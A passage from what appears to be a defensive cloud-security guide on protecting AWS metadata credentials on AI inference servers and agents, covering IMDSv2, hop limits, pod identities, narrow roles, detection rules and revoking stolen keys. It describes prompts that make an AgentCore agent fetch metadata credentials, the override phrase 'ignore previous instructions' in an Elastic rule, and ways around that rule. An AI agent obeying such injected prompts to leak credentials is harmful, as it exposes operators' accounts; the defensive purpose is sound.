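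A company can require the token by default across its whole account in an AWS region, but the default applies only to machines started afterwards. Settings in a launch template, the saved description from which a company starts similar machines, also override it. If an old template makes the token optional, new machines started from it will still allow IMDSv1, and the operator may never notice. AWS has a separate enforcement setting that blocks any attempt to start a machine with IMDSv1 enabled. Operators can then see from the failed starts which templates to correct.

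### The hop limit in containers

Clusters also need a hop limit of 1, because code in a container can request a token. AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2* (2020) said that a limit of 1 was incompatible with containerised applications, and AWS raised the default to 2 for EKS machines. AWS has since returned it to 1 for some of them, so the default depends on how the machine starts.

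| Type of machine | Default hop limit |
|---|---|
| A virtual machine started from a standard Amazon Linux 2023 image | 2 |
| An EKS machine with Amazon Linux 2023 and no launch template | 1 |
| An EKS machine whose launch template specifies a custom image | 2 |
| An EKS Auto Mode machine | 1, which operators cannot change |

The first row is from AWS's *IMDSv2*, the next two are from AWS's *Upgrade from Amazon Linux 2 to Amazon Linux 2023*, and the last is from AWS's *Learn about Amazon EKS Auto Mode Managed instances*. The third row matters to AI companies because they often build their own images to include GPU drivers.

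The limit also fails for some types of container network. Latacora tested a limit of 1 in Elastic Container Service (ECS), AWS's simpler alternative to Kubernetes, on a machine that required tokens.

| Network mode in ECS | Could the container get the machine's credentials? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| `bridge`: containers share a virtual network inside the machine | No | None needed |
| `awsvpc`: each task (a group of containers) has its own network interface | Yes | Set `ECS_AWSVPC_BLOCK_IMDS` to `true` |
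| `host`: the container uses the machine's own network | Yes | None that keeps the container's own role working |

The `awsvpc` result is surprising because AWS recommends that mode for its finer control over traffic. Latacora also describes ECScape, an attack in which a container with few permissions uses the machine's credentials to get the credentials of other containers on the same machine. On Fargate, where AWS provides the machines, each task has its own isolated environment.

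Host networking bypasses the limit in Kubernetes as well, and network policies usually don't apply to pods that use it. AWS therefore recommends forbidding untrusted pods from using host networking, with a rule that checks each pod before the cluster starts it. An inference server spread over several machines may use host networking for speed, in which case its operator has to restrict the permissions of the machine's role instead.

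### Software that needs the metadata service

A hop limit of 1 breaks some legitimate software. A practitioner's blog post, *AWS EKS vulnerability* (2026), lists three examples. AWS's load balancer controller can no longer look up the ID of its network, so the operator has to supply it. A storage driver logs an error and then gets the information from Kubernetes. Flux, a deployment tool, can't download container images until it has its own role.

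AWS's support site, AWS re:Post, suggests raising the hop limit to 2 for programs such as the node termination handler, which reacts when AWS is about to shut down a machine. Running that one program with host networking is safer than raising the limit for every pod, and AWS prescribes host networking in Auto Mode for pods that must have access to the metadata service. The operator must trust any program run this way completely.

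### Switching the service off

An operator can disable the metadata service for a whole machine. This blocks every request to it, including those from an intruder's own code, and needs no network rule. However, nothing on the machine can then use the machine's role.

AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, a guide for EKS, advises against turning off the metadata service on machines in a cluster because some components need it. Each machine also relies on the service for the role credentials it uses to log in to the cluster.

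A standalone inference server is a better candidate for disabling the metadata service, especially if its image already contains the model. If the server needs its role only to download the model at start-up, the operator can disable the service afterwards, since AWS allows this change without a restart. The operator has to do this on each new machine, and the server has to send its logs by a route that doesn't need the role.

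### Giving each container its own identity

Blocking the metadata service is much easier if the containers don't depend on it. EKS has two ways to give a pod its own role through its service account, so a pod running a vision model can read the model files without using the machine's permissions.

Amazon EKS has two ways to give a pod its own role. In the older one, IAM Roles for Service Accounts (IRSA), the cluster puts a signed token in a file inside the pod. AWS's software libraries send the token to AWS's Security Token Service, which returns temporary credentials for the role. The newer one, EKS Pod Identity, also puts a token in a file, but an agent on each machine exchanges it for the credentials. AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works* gives the agent's address as 169.254.170.23.

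Neither takes the machine's role away. AWS's guide warns that a pod with its own role "can still inherit the rights" of the machine, so the block is still necessary. Old keys can also keep a pod from using its new role. The libraries look for credentials in a fixed order and use the first they find, so a pod with keys left in its environment variables keeps using them, and the operator may believe that the new role is in use.

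An SSRF attack that can only send a plain GET request can't get credentials from the EKS Pod Identity agent. Datadog Security Labs' *Deep dive into the new Amazon EKS Pod Identity feature* (2023) found that the agent requires the pod's token in an `Authorization` header, which an image loader doesn't send. The other clouds and ECS protect their credentials differently.

| Source of the container's credentials | Address | What a request must contain |
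|---|---|---|
| EKS Pod Identity | 169.254.170.23 or, on IPv6, fd00:ec2::23 | The pod's token in a header |
| IRSA | AWS's Security Token Service | The pod's token and the name of its role |
| ECS task role | 169.254.170.2 | An ID in the web address that is hard to guess |
| Google's Workload Identity | 169.254.169.254 | The fixed header "Metadata-Flavor: Google" |
| Microsoft Entra Workload ID | Microsoft's login service | The pod's token |

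ECS has the weakest protection against SSRF because the secret is part of the web address. An attacker who knows the secret can get the credentials with a plain GET request through an SSRF flaw that returns the response. Containers keep the secret in an environment variable, so a flaw that exposes those variables, as Chainlit's did, also reveals the secret.

A flaw that exposes files is more damaging under IRSA than under Pod Identity. Anyone with an IRSA token and the role's name can exchange the token for the role's credentials from their own computer until the token expires, which takes up to a day in AWS's example. The Pod Identity agent uses the machine's permissions for the exchange, so an outsider with the token also needs either a way to send it to the agent or the machine's credentials.

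Trend Micro's *An Investigation of AWS Credential Exposure via Overprivileged Containers* shows that the Pod Identity agent sends credentials over unencrypted HTTP, so a pod with host networking and sufficient privileges can read the credentials of other pods on the same machine. AWS replied that this is expected behaviour and that customers must limit such pods. That is reasonable for a pod that already has nearly the same access as the machine itself, but the exposure is another reason to give host networking to very few programs.

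*Kubernetes Security Best Practices*, from the Linux company SUSE, notes that pods can also reach the machine's metadata by default on Google's and Microsoft's cluster services. Google's Workload Identity puts a substitute metadata server on each machine, which gives pods tokens for their own identity instead of the machine's. Pods with host networking bypass the substitute. Microsoft's version works like IRSA and leaves the machine's metadata service reachable, so operators have to block it separately.

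### A vision model on a GPU cluster

Suppose the retailer has moved its vision model to an EKS cluster with GPU machines, and the same cluster runs its refund program. The retailer uses vLLM and builds its own machine images. The table compares a configuration that could easily develop over a few years with a safer one.

| Setting | Before | After | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' links | vLLM downloads them | A fetch proxy downloads them and sends vLLM the picture | vLLM no longer connects to addresses that strangers choose |
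| vLLM's allowlist | Empty | One impossible host, with redirects off | vLLM refuses a link that gets past the website |
| Session token | Optional, from an old launch template | Required, with enforcement for the account | A plain GET gets no credentials, and old templates fail visibly |
| Hop limit | 2, the default with a custom image | 1 | Code in a pod cannot receive a token |
| Metadata service | On | On | The machine needs it to log in to the cluster |
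| IPv6 metadata address | Off | Off | Nothing uses it |
| Host networking | Any pod | Only listed system programs | Such pods bypass the hop limit |
| Access to the model files | Through the machine's role | Through Pod Identity, read-only | Other pods on the machine don't need the files |
| The machine's role | Reads models and training photographs | Only what EKS itself requires | Stolen machine credentials open no customer data |
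| vLLM's outgoing traffic | Unlimited | Model storage, logging, DNS and the Pod Identity agent | An intruder has few places to go or to send data |
| vLLM's Kubernetes token | Present by default | Absent | vLLM never calls the cluster's API |

The fetch proxy runs outside the cluster on a small machine without a role. The retailer can give its storage bucket a private endpoint inside its own network. The endpoint has fixed addresses, so the retailer can limit vLLM's traffic by IP address. Removing the Kubernetes token doesn't affect Pod Identity, which uses a separate token.

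The retailer should first give vLLM its own role and remove any old keys from the environment variables. It should then check in AWS's logs that requests for the model arrive under the new role before taking the bucket permissions away from the machine and lowering the hop limit. If it lowered the limit first, the next machine to start might fail to load the model. The retailer should also give the load balancer controller its network ID before lowering the limit. Finally, somebody should open a command line in an ordinary pod and confirm that a request for a metadata token gets no reply.

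EKS Auto Mode would apply the token requirement and the hop limit by default, and it supports many GPU machine types. But AWS chooses the machine image, so a retailer that depends on its own drivers can't use it.

An attacker who runs code in vLLM's pod could still collect the pod's own credentials and read the model files, but would have to escape from the container before using the machine's credentials to reach the refund program's secrets.

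### The cases against the measures

The table shows whether each measure would have kept the attacker from getting cloud credentials in the earlier cases. For LMDeploy and vLLM, nobody has shown that the metadata service's reply would have reached the attacker, so those cells show only whether the service would have sent it. "Security groups" means rules that permit only a short list of known hosts. The last measure includes a firewall rule on the machine, a working network policy, a hop limit of 1 for containers, and disabling the metadata service. Per-container identity has no column because it closes none of these routes by itself, though it makes the last measure practical.

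| Case | Uploaded media only | Fetch proxy without credentials | Security groups | Session token required | Metadata service blocked or off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One, 2019 | Not stopped: the attack used no media | Not stopped: the firewall itself relayed the request | Not stopped: they don't filter metadata traffic | Partly stopped: a simple relay gets no token, but a command line does | Stopped if the service is off: the firewall has no keys to return |
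| LMDeploy and vLLM, internal address in a link | Stopped: the server follows no links | Stopped: the server receives only the picture | Not stopped: they don't filter metadata traffic | Stopped: the loader sends only GET | Stopped: the request gets no answer |
| LMDeploy, redirect from an outside website | Stopped: the server follows no links | Stopped: the server receives only the picture | Stopped: the server can't reach the attacker's website | Stopped: the redirected request is still a GET | Stopped: the request gets no answer |
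| MLflow, webhook test | Not stopped: a webhook is not media | Partly stopped: only if MLflow sends webhooks through it | Stopped: MLflow can't reach the attacker's website | Stopped: a redirect can't produce a PUT | Stopped: the request gets no answer |
| AgentCore, prompt to an agent | Not stopped: the web tool needs addresses | Partly stopped: it covers only tools that use it | Not stopped: the service is inside the microVM | Partly stopped: a tool that can set the method and headers gets a token | Not stopped: the agent's code needs the service, so operators can't block it |
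| Hugging Face, 2024 | Not stopped: the uploaded model was the attack | Not stopped: the attacker's code bypassed any proxy | Not stopped: they don't filter metadata traffic | Not stopped: the code can request a token | Stopped: the pod can't get the machine's credentials |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Not stopped: the uploaded dataset was the attack | Not stopped: the agent's code bypassed any proxy | Not stopped: they don't filter metadata traffic | Not stopped: the code can request a token | Partly stopped: the agent already had AWS keys from environment variables |

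## Limiting, detecting and revoking stolen credentials

No single measure blocks every route to the metadata service, so an operator also has to plan for an attacker who already has the role's credentials. The damage then depends on what the role permits, how long the credentials last, whether they work from elsewhere, and how soon someone notices the theft.

### How long the credentials work, and where

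AWS machine credentials usually last about six hours. AWS does not apply a role's maximum session length to credentials from the metadata service, so lowering that setting to an hour wouldn't make them expire sooner. Credentials stolen four hours after AWS issued them would work for about two more, but while the flaw stays open, the thief can come back for the next set.

By default the credentials work from any computer, because AWS checks the signature, the expiry time and the role's permissions, but not where the request came from unless a policy takes that into account. PacketMischief can think of almost no legitimate reason to copy them elsewhere, since somebody would have to copy them again every few hours. Another machine can have its own role, and AWS offers IAM Roles Anywhere for computers outside its cloud. Use from an unexpected place is therefore strong evidence of theft.

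A thief can sometimes keep access after stolen credentials expire by first using them to assume another role. AWS limits such a "chained" session to one hour, but the thief can renew it for as long as the original credentials work. If the role can create users, the thief can also create one with a permanent key.

### What thieves do with them

The Capital One thief read storage buckets, but thieves with stolen AWS keys also move from one identity to another. Sysdig describes an intruder who found keys in public storage buckets, changed a cloud function's code to gain more permissions and moved through 19 AWS identities. The intruder then ran AI models on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, and started GPU machines for training.

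Running models at the account owner's expense is called LLMjacking. Brucato's *LLMjacking* (2024), written for Sysdig, describes an early case in which attackers tried stolen keys on Bedrock. He calculated a worst-case cost of over $46,000 a day, assuming attackers used Bedrock's full limit of 500,000 tokens (fragments of text) a minute in each of four AWS regions, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens.

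Real bills have since passed that figure. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports on cases that Google's threat researchers and its incident response firm, Mandiant, handled this year. Attackers ran up more than $100,000 in a day on some victims' accounts, and some bills reached $1 million. One attacker made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and cost the victim nearly $1 million, or roughly $2,000 a minute. That attacker supplied a resale service, Jet Night, which sells unlimited access to models for about $60 a month.

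Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* lists AWS credentials and active session tokens among the usual ways attackers get in. None of the cases these reports describe in detail began at a metadata service, but a machine's credentials would be just as useful to a thief if the machine's role could call hosted models.

A company that doesn't use hosted models is still exposed. In several of Mandiant's cases the AI services were off, and the intruders switched them on. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a similar case from May 2026 that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. AWS-style permission checks blocked the attacker from the models until the attacker obtained temporary credentials, raised their permissions and completed the access requirements in the administration console. The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes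 before the provider's rate limit slowed them. No one could have responded to an alert in that time, so low usage limits and a rule against model access matter more here.

### A narrow role and a broad one

The furniture retailer's inference server loads a model from one bucket and writes logs. For servers like this, Sysdig recommends a policy that permits only listing one named bucket and reading its files. The retailer would add permission to write to one log. Many teams instead attach a ready-made storage role that allows every action on every bucket. AgentCore's first default roles were similarly broad, covering every agent in an account.

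| What a thief could do | Narrow inference role | Broad storage role |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the sofa model | Yes | Yes |
| Copy the training photographs and other buckets | No | Yes |
| Replace the model that customers use | No | Yes |
| Delete files or backups | No | Yes |
| Write false entries in the server's log | Yes | Only if the role also covers logs |
| Assume another role | Only if that role's settings allow it | Only if that role's settings allow it |
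| Run paid AI models | No | Not directly, but possibly with keys found in a bucket |

Even with the narrow role, a thief can copy the model, which may be valuable if the retailer trained it on its own data. The most dangerous permission in the broad role is the right to replace model files. By substituting a malicious Pickle file, the thief could gain access to every new machine that loads the model, long after the credentials have expired.

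For an existing server, an administrator can have AWS's Access Analyzer draft a policy from the permissions a role used over a given period. The draft leaves out permissions the server rarely uses, so the period should include a restart and a model update. The retailer runs its own model and needs no hosted ones, so it can also block all requests to Bedrock with a service control policy, which sets a limit that no role in the account can exceed.

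### Tying credentials to their machine

Since March 2023, each set of machine credentials has carried the ID of the private network (VPC) and the private IP address of the machine that received it, according to AWS's *IAM Roles for Amazon EC2 now provide Credential Control Properties* (2023). An administrator can write a policy that refuses any request whose origin doesn't match these two values, so that stolen credentials don't work from a thief's own computer.

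The comparison works only for requests that travel through a VPC endpoint, a private connection between the customer's network and an AWS service. Requests sent to a service's public address carry no network ID, so the policy denies them even when they come from the right machine. The operator needs an endpoint for every AWS service the machine uses, which costs money. Forgetting one breaks the server.

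AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be used* (2023) advises against checking the IP address alone, because different private networks often reuse the same addresses. Checking the network alone avoids this problem, but a thief with access to another machine in that network can still use the credentials.

Some legitimate requests fail the test and need exceptions:

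- AWS services sometimes act with the role's identity. When a program asks Athena, AWS's query service, to search files in storage, the request for the files comes from Athena. The condition `aws:ViaAWSService` lets such calls through.
- A machine with an encrypted disk needs AWS's key service when it mounts the disk. AWS added this exception a month after publishing the policy. Security Boulevard's *A new incentive for using AWS VPC endpoints* (2023) reproduces the earlier text, and an operator who copied it could find that machines no longer mount their disks.
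- Some services have no VPC endpoint. The policy can leave out their actions, but a thief can then use those actions from anywhere.
- An administrator can exempt a role by giving it a tag. Anyone who can tag roles can then remove the protection.

The two values exist only in credentials that AWS issued to an EC2 machine. If the retailer gave vLLM's pod its own role through EKS Pod Identity, the policy would no longer cover the credentials that give access to the model bucket. For that role, the retailer can write the network's ID directly into the bucket's policy, as administrators did before 2023.

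The binding is of no use against an intruder who runs code on the machine, because that code's requests come from the right place.

### Three places to look for misuse

The inference server's log is the earliest record of a forged request, if it includes the addresses the server contacted. Sysdig recommends logging the destination IP address of each outgoing request and raising an alert for link-local, loopback and private addresses. An image loader normally has no reason to contact such an address, so false alarms should be rare, except at companies that keep images on an internal server. A fetch proxy is a convenient place to log these addresses along with the customer and the original link, but the log won't include anything an intruder's own code does.

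Operators can run Falco, an open-source program that monitors running processes for suspicious behaviour, on the machine itself. It has rules for connections to the metadata services of AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, from containers and from the host, and for the ECS address that supplies container credentials. These rules apply regardless of which software makes the connection, so such a rule would have caught the first request in the LMDeploy session. Datadog suggests looking for commands such as a `curl` request to the metadata address. That detects an intruder using a command line but not a forged image request, because the server handles that request without starting a new program.

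Sysdig's guide to rule writing explains that Falco's EC2 container rule is off by default because some containers have good reasons to use the metadata service. An operator who installs Falco and changes nothing may wrongly believe the rule is active. Harmless requests are even more common outside containers. Elastic's *Unusual Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) API Request* lists the security scanners Rapid7 and Nessus and Amazon's management agent, SSM, as sources of false alarms. detection.fyi's *Suspicious Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) API Request* adds start-up scripts and in-house programs, and recommends checking the command, the program that started it and the time.

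Excluding a whole directory or program name quickly silences these alarms, but an intruder who can write to that directory can then evade detection by working from there. It is better to reduce the legitimate traffic. Once a pod has its own role and the cluster blocks its path to the metadata service, it has almost no reason to contact the service, so even a single attempt deserves attention. The alert shows only that a program made the connection, so the operator still has to find out whether the service returned anything.

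Amazon GuardDuty, a service that searches AWS logs for signs of attack, has two findings for stolen machine credentials. The one whose name ends in `InstanceCredentialExfiltration.OutsideAWS` covers use from a computer outside AWS, and the one ending in `InstanceCredentialExfiltration.InsideAWS` covers use from another AWS account. Using the credentials from a different machine in the same account would probably trigger neither.

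These alerts are the most convincing because legitimate software rarely moves the credentials. The main source of false alarms is companies that route their cloud machines' internet traffic through their own data centre, which makes it appear to come from outside AWS. AWS's *Suppression rules in GuardDuty* recommends suppressing a finding only after repeated false positives. A suppression rule should name the data centre's exit address, because suppressing the whole finding type would also hide real thefts.

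Elastic has rules that may give an earlier sign. Thieves often start by asking AWS which identity the credentials belong to, and one rule reports when a machine's role is used to make this request from a network operator not seen before. Another reports when one access token is used from several addresses. For LLMjacking, Brucato found that the attackers sent Bedrock deliberately invalid requests, because the type of error showed whether the keys could run a model. Sysdig has a rule that detects this error. The attackers also checked whether Bedrock was recording prompts, and a tool connected with them avoids accounts where it is. AWS's general log, CloudTrail, doesn't record prompts, so turning on Bedrock's own logging preserves evidence and may deter some thieves.

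These measures help only if alerts reach someone who acts on them. In July 2026, Hugging Face's monitoring connected the signs but did not alert the staff on duty.

### Elastic's rule for prompts

Elastic also has a rule for AgentCore that searches the text callers send to an agent. It looks for metadata addresses and paths, the names of AWS keys, and phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" combined with words such as "secret" or "exfiltrate". The rule runs every ten minutes and needs the agent's application logs, which the operator must first send to Elastic.

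The rule reports attempts even if the model refused, which is useful because an attacker who fails once may try again. But it matches fixed text, so a link that redirects gets past it, and it has other gaps:

- An instruction hidden in a web page or document isn't in the caller's prompt, so the rule misses most indirect prompt injections.

- The list has the usual IPv4 form of the metadata address but not its IPv6 address or the long-number form that Ullrich found in scans.
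- A request for "your temporary cloud login", or the same request in German, matches nothing.
- The rule reads a field called `prompt`. An agent whose code takes its input from a differently named field would probably escape it.

It also produces false alarms, from security tests and from honest questions about AWS. A shopping agent should see few of these, while an assistant for cloud engineers would see many every day.

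An alert can come ten minutes after a single message has given away the credentials. The rule is therefore worth having as a simple way to notice that somebody is probing the agent, but the absence of an alert is weak evidence that nobody has stolen the credentials. Elastic advises checking whether the agent's role was active outside AgentCore around the same time, which would also find thefts whose prompts the rule missed.

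### Responding to a theft

The operator has to close the flaw or disconnect the server from the internet early, because otherwise the intruder can collect fresh credentials after each countermeasure. An operator who suspects that the intruder ran code should also save a copy of the disk before replacing the machine.

AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that ends a role's sessions. The button attaches a policy to the role, `AWSRevokeOlderSessions`, that denies every action to credentials issued before a cutoff. The cutoff is about 30 seconds in the future, to give the policy time to spread. An administrator can also write such a policy by hand with a different cutoff, using the condition `aws:TokenIssueTime`. The policy affects every machine that shares the role.

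The policy also blocks the operator's own server, and for longer than one might expect. *Containing Compromised EC2 Credentials Without (Hopefully) Breaking Things* (Mogull, 2023) compares four ways to cut off a thief's access, most of which Mogull had tested in training labs.

| Action | Does it stop the thief? | Does the application keep working? |
|---|---|---|
| Deny everything to the role | Yes | No, every request fails |
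| Revoke older sessions | Yes | Not until the old credentials expire, because the metadata service keeps handing them out |
| Give the machine a new role and block the old one | Yes | Not until the program fetches new credentials, typically 15 minutes before the old ones expire |
| Accept only requests through an endpoint in the machine's network | Yes, unless the thief has access to that network | Yes |

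Revoking credentials doesn't refresh the metadata service, so it can keep supplying the revoked ones for up to six hours. Replacing the machine avoids the wait, because AWS issues the new machine's credentials after the cut-off. It also removes anything an intruder left on the disk, provided that the operator builds the new machine from a clean image with the flaw fixed. Removing the role from the instance profile, which links the role to the machine, is not a quick alternative, as AWS warns that this can take up to an hour.

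An operator could start the replacement before revoking the stolen credentials, which avoids an outage but gives the thief more time. If the role can read customers' data or call paid models, revoking at once is better. An hour without sofa suggestions costs less than letting the theft continue at $2,000 a minute.

Revoking stolen credentials doesn't fully protect an EKS cluster, because logging in to the cluster doesn't depend on the role's permissions. A thief could probably keep logging in as the machine until the credentials expire. To prevent this, the operator has to remove the role from the cluster's list of accepted machine roles and give the replacement machines a new role. The thief may also have requested tokens for pods on the machine, which stop working once the operator deletes the pods.

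The next step is to find out what the thief did. CloudTrail lists requests by access key, so an administrator can trace how the stolen credentials were used and which other roles the thief assumed. Each of those roles needs its own revocation, because the policy on the first role doesn't cover them. The administrator can also look for new users and keys, GPU machines in regions the company never uses, and newly enabled AI services. In one of Google's cases, the intruder had disguised a backdoor account as an internal tool for reducing bills.

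By default, CloudTrail doesn't record reads of individual files in storage. Without that logging, the operator should assume that the thief copied everything the role could read. Every password, key and token in those files needs replacing, including any in start-up scripts and old backups, because revoking the role doesn't invalidate them. A narrow role makes this job much shorter. The retailer's role, for example, might cover only one bucket of model files that contains no secrets.

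### Why deleting a stored key is not enough

Some operators keep a permanent AWS key in an environment variable instead of using a role. If somebody steals the key, deleting it stops new requests signed with it. But the thief may already have exchanged it for temporary credentials, as the attacker in CrowdStrike's case did. These have their own expiry time, and deleting the original key doesn't end them. Netskope's *Securing AWS temporary tokens* warns that an attacker can use them to stay in the account.

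AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* lists a default lifetime of 12 hours for temporary credentials and a maximum of 36, much longer than the usual six hours for a machine's credentials. Temporary credentials remain formally valid until they expire, but AWS checks their permissions at every request, so a policy that denies everything makes them useless sooner. One AWS guide describes this as revoking a role's sessions, while AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that temporary credentials "cannot be revoked".

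The operator therefore has to delete the key and deny the user's permissions until the longest possible session has expired. If the thief used the key to assume a role, the operator also has to revoke that role's sessions. A policy based on `aws:TokenIssueTime` can't replace deleting the key, because requests signed with a permanent key don't contain an issue time.

Removing permissions is also weaker than denying them. A storage bucket's own policy can grant a user or role access, and this grant can remain in effect after an administrator removes the identity's other permissions. An explicit denial on the user or role overrides the bucket's grant.
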